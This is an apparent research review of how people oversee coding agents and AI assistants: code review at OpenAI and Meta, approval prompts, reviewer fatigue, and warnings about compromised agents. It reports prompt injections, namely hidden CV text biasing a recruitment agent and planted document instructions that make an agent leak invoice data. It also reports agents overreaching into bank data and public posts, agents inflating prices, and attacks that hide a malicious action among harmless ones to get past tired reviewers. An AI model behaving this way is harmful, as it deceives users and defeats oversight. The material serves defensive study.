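Few respondents wanted agents to stop asking for approval altogether. In the same survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Kiro's "always ask" rules can cover sensitive code, but an automated approver can respond to ambiguous instructions only if it detects the ambiguity. Developers could also look for mistakes afterwards, and 57.9% of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues wanted a lasting record of what their agents had done. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept or audited such records, so many would struggle to check what an automated approver had allowed.

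## Code review when agents write faster than people can read

A developer who approves an agent's commands without reading them may still read the resulting code. Most software companies have someone review new code before it joins the main project. Reviewers used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, which Osmani calls a "happy accident" in *Agentic Code Review*. Agents now write much faster than anyone can read, so review delays more finished work than it used to.

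Developers and agents propose changes in pull requests, which show the lines to add or remove. A merge gate is a condition that a pull request must meet before its changes enter the main code, such as passing automated tests or getting a colleague's approval. Teams often use three measures to track how well they deliver software. Lead time is how long a finished change takes to reach the live product after a developer saves it. Deployment frequency is how often the team releases new code, and the change failure rate is the share of releases that cause an incident or need an urgent fix.

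Of the three, the change failure rate comes closest to measuring protection, but it can improve while users become worse off. If a team goes from 100 releases with five failures to 1,000 releases with 20, its failure rate falls from 5% to 2%, but its users suffer four times as many failures. Agents make this more likely because they produce so many changes.

Some benchmarks count review only as delay. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026), which covers 8.1 million pull requests, rates a team's review time as "needs focus" if reviews take more than 24 hours and "elite" if they take less than three, even if the team approves everything unread.

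### OpenAI's product written by Codex

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Over five months, Codex produced about a million lines, including tests and documentation, in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed it at first and seven by the end, and the team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

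People could review the pull requests but didn't have to. Codex reviewed its own changes, asked other agents for reviews, and revised the code until all the agents approved. The team let few checks block a merge. When a test failed intermittently, they often ran it again later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo reasons that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can attend to.

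The team's figures show why full review was unattractive. A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per request, and the total came to 2,300 lines per engineer per day. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, each engineer would have spent almost six hours a day reading, and the whole million lines would have taken 2,500 hours. Suppose this review would have caught a fault in 5% of the pull requests. Skipping it would then have let through 75 faults, but still saved time if they took less than about 33 hours each to find and fix. Because Codex wrote the fixes, most faults probably took far less.

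However, corrections used to take the engineers a fifth of their week. They spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Later they wrote rules for good code into the project and had Codex look for violations in the background and propose repairs. A person could review most of these repairs in under a minute. The repairs are pull requests too, so if the total of 1,500 includes them, a mistake and its correction count as two pieces of finished work.

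The custom checks also did some of the work of human reviewers by enforcing strict rules about which parts of the program could depend on which others. Their error messages included instructions to Codex for fixing violations. Böckeler (2026) notes in *Harness Engineering* that the measures OpenAI describes focus on keeping the code maintainable, and finds too little about verifying that the product does what it should. Lopopolo does describe Codex running the application to reproduce bugs and confirm fixes. But Codex also wrote the tests, so if it misunderstood a requirement, the code and the test could be wrong in the same way.

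Lopopolo gives no count of bugs or incidents, and Böckeler points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain software. The account shows that a team can quickly build a working product with optional review, but not how many faults users encountered.

### When corrections are expensive

Lopopolo writes that so few merge gates "would be irresponsible in a low-throughput environment". A team that produces three pull requests a week can read them all with little delay, so it would gain little by skipping review. But high throughput alone doesn't justify skipping it, because how much harm a mistake could do matters too. OpenAI's product was a beta with hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, so most mistakes probably had limited consequences.

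The reasoning fails when nobody can undo the error. A later pull request can repair a faulty program, but it can't make a leaked password secret again or restore records that had no backup. In the example above, one fault that took up more than 2,500 hours of work would cancel the entire saving. Teams can keep review optional for most code and still require it for changes that handle payments, credentials or stored data.

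It also fails when nobody notices the error. Unlike a crash, a small rounding error on every invoice may go unnoticed for months, while the number of affected invoices grows every day. Lopopolo reports that Codex copies patterns already in the project, including poor ones, so an early mistake may appear in dozens of places before anyone finds it. He adds that the team doesn't yet know how well the structure of a program written entirely by agents will hold up over several years.

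Reviews by other agents could catch some of these errors, but public evidence on them is weak. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Ferdous, 2026) reports that GitHub pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers were merged 45.2% of the time, compared with 68.4% for those with comments only from people. Ferdous concludes that AI should support human reviewers, not replace them. However, project owners may have ignored the least promising pull requests, leaving only AI reviewers to comment on them. Merging also indicates little about the quality of the code afterwards, according to a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents cited in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026).

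### DORA's research on approval boards

People who favour fewer mandatory checks often cite research from before coding agents existed. DORA, a research programme now run by Google, studied companies where a manager or a committee outside the team, often called a change advisory board, had to approve each release. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that, in the 2019 results, external approval was associated with slower delivery, and that there was no evidence it was associated with fewer failed changes.

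DORA's explanation is that slow approval can itself reduce safety. If a board meets every two weeks, teams save up their changes and release them together. A large release is harder to check, and the cause of a failure is harder to find. Companies may respond to the failure by adding approvals, which makes releases larger still. Board members may also know too little about the code to judge it.

DORA surveyed people who work on software about how their organisations approve changes and how well they deliver, then looked for statistical relationships between the answers. This can't establish that boards have no effect. Suppose banks have complicated systems in which 20% of releases would fail, and boards reduce this to 10%. If simpler companies have no boards and 10% of their releases also fail, a survey would find no relationship, even though the boards had halved the banks' failures. The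 change failure rate also counts a brief outage and a catastrophic loss of data as one failure each, so a board that prevented only the worst accidents would barely change it.

The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, draws a stronger conclusion than such data support. In a passage quoted by the software company Kosli, the book reports no correlation between external approval and the change failure rate, then concludes that external approval "simply doesn't work" to make systems more stable.

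Other evidence suggests that many boards did little checking. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, reviewed technology changes that financial companies made in 2019. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes, and that some boards had never rejected one. As with approval prompts, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because teams may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. But major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident, so the boards did have problems to catch.

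The FCA also found that changes were more successful at companies with strong governance and risk management. *The New Change Management* similarly reports from Forrester's research that effective change management was strongly correlated with system availability, but sending every change to a board was not. The problem may therefore be giving every change the same heavy review.

None of this supports removing human review. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, that automated tests catch faults early, and that high-risk changes get additional scrutiny. OpenAI's team kept the automated tests but made review by a colleague optional.

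### How Meta paired speed with attention

Meta tried to speed up code review without removing the human reviewer. Meta (2022) wrote that every change "must be reviewed, without exception", but that slow reviews meant people got less done. The company measured how long each change waited for a reviewer to act. In early 2021, the median wait was only a few hours, but the slowest quarter of changes could take up to a day longer. Engineers' satisfaction depended most on those slow cases, so Meta made the 75th percentile of waiting time its main target.

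A target like this encourages rubber-stamping, since the fastest way to finish a review is to approve the change unread. Meta therefore added a second measure, "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change. Suppose a change waits five hours and a reviewer then reads it for ten minutes. A reminder could cut the wait to four hours either by getting the reviewer to start an hour earlier or by annoying the reviewer into clicking "accept". Eyeball Time would stay at ten minutes in the first case but drop to a few seconds in the second.

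*Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) reports a randomised trial of the reminders at Meta. When a change had gone 24 hours without any action, a program called NudgeBot messaged the people most likely to respond. According to DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, the trial lasted 28 days, with about 15,000 developers receiving reminders and 16,000 in the comparison group. Meta assigned people who often reviewed each other's code to the same group, so that the reminders would have little effect on the comparison group. The average time in review fell by 6.8%, and the share of changes that took more than three days fell by 11.9%. Reviewers spent about as long looking at the code as before.

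Two later papers report further trials. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, 2025) suspected that when an author asked a whole team for a review, each member left it to someone else. Naming one person cut the time in review by 11.6%. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*) tested extra scrutiny for the changes a model rated most likely to cause an incident.

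| Change tested at Meta | Effect on delay | Effect on time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders about stalled reviews | −6.8% | No significant change |
| Naming one reviewer instead of a team | −11.6% | No significant change |
| Extra reviewer and a warning for the riskiest 5% | +0.45% | +0.97% |
| Better-matched reviewer for the riskiest 2.5% | No significant change | +10.79% |

The reminders and named reviewers worked because most of the delay was waiting, which a company can shorten without asking anyone to read faster. This is good evidence that a speed target doesn't have to weaken a check, at least when the company also watches for the obvious way to cheat.

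Eyeball Time is still only a rough measure of protection. It records how long someone looks at a page, not whether they understand it or find the bug. If managers rewarded individual reviewers for high viewing times, some would leave pages open while they did something else. The measure also needs adjusting for the size of the change. If reviewers spend the same ten minutes on changes that are twice as long, they spend half as much time on each line, but the average viewing time stays the same. Rigby and colleagues mention a commercial review tool that has compared viewing time with the size of the change since 2006.

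### Meta's riskiest and safest changes

The trial on risky changes provides unusually direct evidence that designing for speed can weaken a check. To reduce delay, Meta's existing software recommended the reviewers most likely to take any action at all on a change. Engineers complained that it often failed to pick the best person for a risky one. Paraspatki and colleagues built a new version that favoured people with recent, substantial experience of the relevant code. The reviewers it recommended left 9.9% more comments, and the process did not become measurably slower.

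The extra-reviewer trial covered 15,794 changes. Authors who tried to merge a risky change without the right approval saw a warning, which they could bypass by giving a reason. Reviewers wrote 6.2% more comments, and 9.56% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. Authors also abandoned 13% more changes. Paraspatki and colleagues interpret the increase in abandoned changes as caution, but some of those changes may have been harmless and useful. The researchers didn't measure incidents, and an author can sometimes lower a risk score without making the code safer.

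By 2026, agents had made it much harder for Meta's reviewers to keep up. Adams, Banga and colleagues report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) that the average change had more than doubled in length in a year, and that each developer made 51% more changes. That implies about three times as many lines per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

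Meta responded by dropping the rule that a person must review every change. Its RADAR system first excludes sensitive code and unproven sources of automated changes. A risk model then scores the remaining changes, and a language model reads the code and accepts a change only if it finds no sign of risk and its confidence is at least eight out of ten. Changes that pass every check can merge without human review, and the rest go to a person. RADAR reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000.

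Meta's engineers later reversed changes that RADAR handled a third as often as other changes, and those RADAR handled caused incidents at a fiftieth of the usual rate. But RADAR handles the changes that looked safest to begin with, so these figures don't show that it reviews as well as a person. In an illustration from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents. A change in that group would be, on average, 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one of the rest, even if every change got the same review. A fairer test would randomly assign some eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

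Adams and colleagues say RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible. DX's *What are code reviews even for* interprets this as 3.3 times faster, or about 70% less time. The main justification for RADAR is that it frees reviewers to focus on riskier code, but the RADAR paper gives no viewing times to show that they did. DX also points out that reviewers learn how a system works by reading each other's changes. A company that automates most reviews may have fewer people who understand the code when it breaks.

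### Review times and unreviewed code in 2025 and 2026

Outside Meta, studies disagree about how often people review what agents write. The figures below come from public projects on GitHub.

| Source | Agent pull requests counted | Share with no human review |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all projects | 33,596, merged or not | 84% |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with human pull requests too | 9,616, merged or not | 70% |
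| Agarwal and colleagues, mid-2025 | Merged only | Over 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, early 2026 | Merged only | Approaching 14% |
| Amplifying, May to June 2026 | 230, merged only | 44% |

Much of the 84% reflects the kind of project. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, also counted pull requests written by people. In projects that had both kinds, their data imply that 69% of people's pull requests had no human review, compared with 70% of agents'. The content of the reviews differed more. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% on people's work. GitHub's records also don't include any reading a developer does before submitting the code.

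*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agent work merged without human review fell over time, from over half towards the 14% that is normal for human work. Approval fatigue would predict the opposite, and the paper cites another study in which individual reviewers did comment less and approve more over time. Both findings could be true if projects adopted stricter rules while each reviewer grew less attentive.

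Agarwal and colleagues find that agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if the developer who asked for the code counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. That developer was the only person who examined the code in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of people's.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found a much higher unreviewed share than Agarwal and colleagues did for early 2026, but its sample was very small. Half of the merged Codex pull requests went through within 11 minutes, which leaves little time to read a long change.

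Figures from inside companies are more worrying. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses records from 22,000 developers to compare the two quarters when each team used AI tools least with the two when it used them most.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
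| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

Review became both slower and less complete, as one would expect if reviewers had more code than they could handle. Faros AI's 2025 study had found smaller increases of 91% in review time and 9% in bugs, according to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. The two studies covered different sets of companies, so the difference between them isn't reliable evidence of a trend.

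The figure for incidents per pull request needs particular caution. It is the number of incidents divided by the number of pull requests, though Faros AI describes it as the probability that a merged change causes an incident. For incidents to rise by 57.9% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%, the number of pull requests would also have to fall by more than half, yet Faros AI reports that each developer merged 16.2% more. The measures probably come from different groups of companies. The increase in monthly incidents is easier to interpret, though other things also changed over the two years, and Faros AI sells software for tracking such measures.

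Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in this data, so the data mostly describes people who submit code that AI helped them write. It can't show what happens when agents submit most of the work, as at OpenAI, or whether the additional review time was useful. Faros AI took the review times from task-tracking systems, which count a change as "in review" both while someone is reading it and while it waits in a queue. Without a measure like Eyeball Time, a manager can't tell whether the delay comes from more careful reading, which may be worth keeping, or from a longer wait.

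## Experiments that measure protection and burden together

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by planting the dangerous actions themselves. They then know what each reviewer missed and can compare it with the time and prompts the review took. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026.

### Three ways to approve an assistant's actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three permission designs on 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and trip planning. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly about the trip.

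One group allowed or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, which allowed eight actions and referred ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting, and opening private information. Five necessary actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

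| | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

A company that counted only prompts would rank automated review first, standing rules a close second and approving each action a distant third. But approving each action blocked the most overreach, and standing rules blocked the least. The company could truthfully advertise that standing rules cut prompts by 40%, even though they let through about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person than approving each action did.

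After adjusting for the order and type of action, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between automated review and approving each action could be due to chance. Automated review therefore removed 44% of the prompts with little or no loss of protection, while standing rules removed about as many with a large loss.

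The standing rules didn't reliably save time either. The adjusted saving was 13 seconds, but the confidence interval runs from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Answering prompts took this group about 98 seconds per person, so writing the rules must have taken about 31 seconds. On a second day like the first, participants could reuse the rules and save about 45 seconds, nearly a third of the time it takes to approve everything.

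### Why the standing rules blocked less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule prompts the participant to decide when the action comes up. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group (seven for each of 35 people), the rules blocked 31 and allowed 15. The other 199 produced prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

The rule-writers' 67% approval rate was much higher than the 40% among people asked to approve each action and the 46% among those with automated review. If the rule-writers had refused as often as people asked to approve each action, their design would have blocked 61% of overreach, slightly more than approving each action did. The design's weakness therefore came mostly from how people answered the prompts.

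Yan warns that the approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because people with the strictest views may have chosen "never" and so seen fewer prompts. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the 133 approvals are still 54% of all 245 actions, including those that produced no prompt.

The study can't show why people approved so much. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the real dangers, but that is a guess. Many also approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want. Of the 56 prompted actions that matched an example the participant had marked "never" before the simulated day, participants approved 24. This group felt about as much in control as the other groups.

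Participants had no real money or messages at risk, and overreach meant only an action the user hadn't requested. One such action was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people in every group approved and many users would welcome. Without that call, people still approved 61% of overreach prompts under standing rules, compared with 32% when approving each action and 40% with automated review. Yan added 19 people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger without them.

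The automated reviewer flagged all seven cases of overreach, so every failure in its group came from a person approving an action it had flagged. If it had blocked the ten actions it referred to a person, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the eleven necessary actions. That is a lot of lost work, but if the reviewer could tell necessary actions from overreach, a user could restore it by answering three prompts instead of ten.

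### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Yan's participants finished in minutes, so the study can't show what happens to someone who reviews actions all day. Turan's simulation covers that case, using this formula for the reviewer's reliability:

*r*(*n*) = max(*r*ₘᵢₙ, 1 − *s* × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

Here *r*(*n*) is the chance of catching a dangerous action after *n* reviews, *C* is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before fatigue sets in, *s* is the 0.02 drop in that chance with each review beyond *C*, and *r*ₘᵢₙ is the minimum chance, 0.2. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions after 70 reviews and reaches the 20% minimum after 90.

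An automated guard scores each of 125 actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action can get through because the guard never sends it or because the reviewer is too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when reviewing everything |
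|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Readers can roughly check the last column by hand. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches all the dangerous actions among the first 50 actions, an average of 59% among the next 40, and 20% among the remaining 35. If dangerous actions were spread evenly, the reviewer would miss about 36% of them. Turan's 39% is slightly higher, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late.

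The safest share is still far above the reviewer's capacity. For someone who can do only ten careful reviews, sending 80 actions is safest, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous ones, while an action that skips review is never caught. The exact percentages also depend on the test set, in which two-thirds of the actions were dangerous. The best share could be quite different in ordinary work, where very few actions are dangerous.

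An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a reviewer capacity of 25, a cautious guard sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, and an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success. With a guard that sent only 26%, the chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either guard.

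Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the best available comparison is Anthropic's paid testers. Their catch rate fell during sessions, as the model predicts, but even early on it was about 17%, below the minimum that Turan set for an exhausted reviewer.

Reviewers' habits can also change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the change, but approval of human pull requests in the same projects did not rise.

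Meanwhile, the median time between opening a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think the requests waited longer in a queue and reviewers spent less time reading them. If so, reviews took much longer to arrive even though reviewers did less checking.

### Warnings about compromised agents

Approval prompts rely on the agent describing its work honestly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested what people notice when it doesn't. They recruited 303 people, most of whom used language models often, and gave each three tasks with a secretly compromised agent. In one task, hidden text in a CV led a recruitment agent to favour that candidate. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes.

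Each participant saw one of three warnings:

| Warning | Risk noticed |
|---|---|
| A single notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that stopped work when the output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

The interrupting alert did best, but its lead over the reminder could be due to chance, and the reminder didn't interrupt anyone's work. The share of people who could describe what had gone wrong was 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert, so most people who saw the alert still missed the attack.

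The alert helped much more on some tasks than others. Compared with the notice, it raised detection from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. A person can see at a glance that a letter is badly written, but has to look up fares to discover that the agent has inflated a price. This explanation is plausible, though the tasks differed in other ways too. It suggests that an interruption should come with a quick way to check the problem.

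Participants didn't seem to resent being interrupted by the alert. Average pleasantness ratings were highest with the alert, both among those who noticed an attack (3.96) and among those who missed it (4.59). But the highest average came from people who missed the attack despite the alert, and some participants took the alert's presence as a sign that the system was safe. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys could easily conclude that such a warning was working.

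Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how people would respond if most alerts were false. Earlier research on browser warnings suggests that they would pay less attention. The alert itself may also have prompted some people to report something unusual. The group sizes are unclear because Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 in their methods but give 183, 60 and 60 in their results.

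### Showing the consequences of an approval

Some actions look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Malicious instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

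Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that repeats the user's original instruction, names the exact file and recipient, and states that the file contains data from the raw invoices. They compared it with three other prompts. Eighty volunteers, 20 per prompt, each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time | Workload score |
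|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

A designer who wanted the fastest prompt would choose the short description, but people approved more than twice as many unsafe actions with it as with the consequence-based prompt. Yet people also approved more unsafe actions with the full log, which took them about five seconds longer to answer than the consequence-based prompt and contained the same facts. The consequence-based prompt's advantage over the log in unsafe approvals is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 points has a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

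Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe actions are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Showing the consequence-based prompt instead of the short description for every action would then add about 15 hours of reading, and block about 190 more harmless actions, for each additional unsafe action caught. If a filter first selected a group in which one action in ten was unsafe, each additional catch would take about nine minutes of extra reading and block fewer than two more harmless actions. A slow, informative prompt therefore makes sense for a small number of suspicious actions.

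Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind the prompt as an automatic block, on a separate set of attacks. For one agent, unsafe actions ran in 52 of 120 attacks without the block and in six with it. The number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds, compared with half a minute for a person. The software needs a complete record of what the agent has done. When part of the record was missing and the software blocked anything it couldn't assess, only 77% of harmless tasks finished.

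### Finding errors in finished work

A better display can also speed up a reviewer without helping them catch more. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people at a large technology company who reviewed the work of a web-browsing agent. One task in the first study was to compare the cost of aquarium passes and daily tickets, and most of the completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent often guessed a child's price it couldn't find, and only half of the participants in those cases noticed.

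The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People shown a flowchart of the agent's steps recognised 39% of wrong answers. They often missed the others because they accepted a process that looked reasonable. People shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions recognised 65% but took longer. The tasks differed between summaries, so these results were only an early indication of what might work.

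In the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement on that list to the relevant text and screenshots, and compared it with the ordinary record of the agent's steps. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%.

The published averages imply that this small gain did not come from catching more errors. Participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new one did better only because nobody rejected a correct answer with it, whereas two people did with the old one. The new interface also saved time, but participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of seven compared with 3.6 for the old interface.

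Confidence was also a poor guide to performance in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents. Participants' confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while the share of faults they found varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected results but often failed to obtain the evidence that would have revealed the fault. Counting reviewers' actions can therefore overstate how well they check.

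### What to report besides delay

These experiments suggest that a report on a check should include its miss rate, its false-block rate, how much attention it requires and how its performance changes over a session. Even studies designed to examine oversight rarely cover all four.

| Study | Miss rate | False blocks | Attention used | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | Yes | Yes | Prompts and total time | No |
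| Turan | Simulated | No | Number of reviews | Assumed |
| Yu and colleagues | No | No | Comments | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hossain and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Time and workload | No |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Time | No |
| Anthropic's paid testers | Yes | No | Number of prompts | Yes |

Misses and false blocks belong together because a reviewer can reduce misses simply by refusing more. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, separates the two effects with signal detection theory. A reviewer's sensitivity is how well they distinguish bad actions from good ones, and their criterion is how much evidence they need before refusing. Sensitivity is

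*d*′ = *z*(share of bad actions refused) − *z*(share of good actions refused),

where *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, sensitivity works out to about 1.26 with the short description and 1.77 with the consequence-based prompt. People became more suspicious, but also better at telling unsafe actions from harmless ones. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have had to refuse about 29% of harmless actions, instead of 14%, to catch the same share of unsafe ones.

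A company can measure a check's miss rate in real use by planting known faults and counting how many get past it, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes counting the faults that escape both automated monitors and human reviewers. The combined count matters when a company relies on people to catch what its software misses, because reviewers may miss the same faults.

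Experimenters should also publish the number of faults they planted. If a check misses two out of 20, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 1% to 32%. If it misses 20 out of 200, the range narrows to about 6% to 15%. Reviewing 200 planted actions at 20 seconds each would take a little over an hour in total, which a large company could spread across many reviewers.

Planted faults also make approval rates more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing how often reviewers overrule a system with how often the system is known to be wrong. If 3% of an agent's requests are unsafe and a reviewer refuses only 0.5% of all requests, the reviewer catches at most a sixth of the unsafe ones.

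To show how much attention a check takes, a report should give the number of prompts and the total time people spend on the check, including any setup. Both are needed because, in Yan's results, a 40% cut in prompts did not reliably save time.

To show change over a session, the team can report the miss rate separately for, say, the first ten prompts and those after the fiftieth, because an average would hide a decline like the one among Anthropic's testers. The team should follow the same reviewers throughout so that differences between people aren't mistaken for fatigue.

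Delay needs a more precise definition. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to an automated warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. When a check runs after the action, this delay is a measure of danger, because a shorter one gives damage less time to spread. The time an approval prompt holds up an agent is a measure of lost work, so a team that added the two figures together would be combining different quantities.
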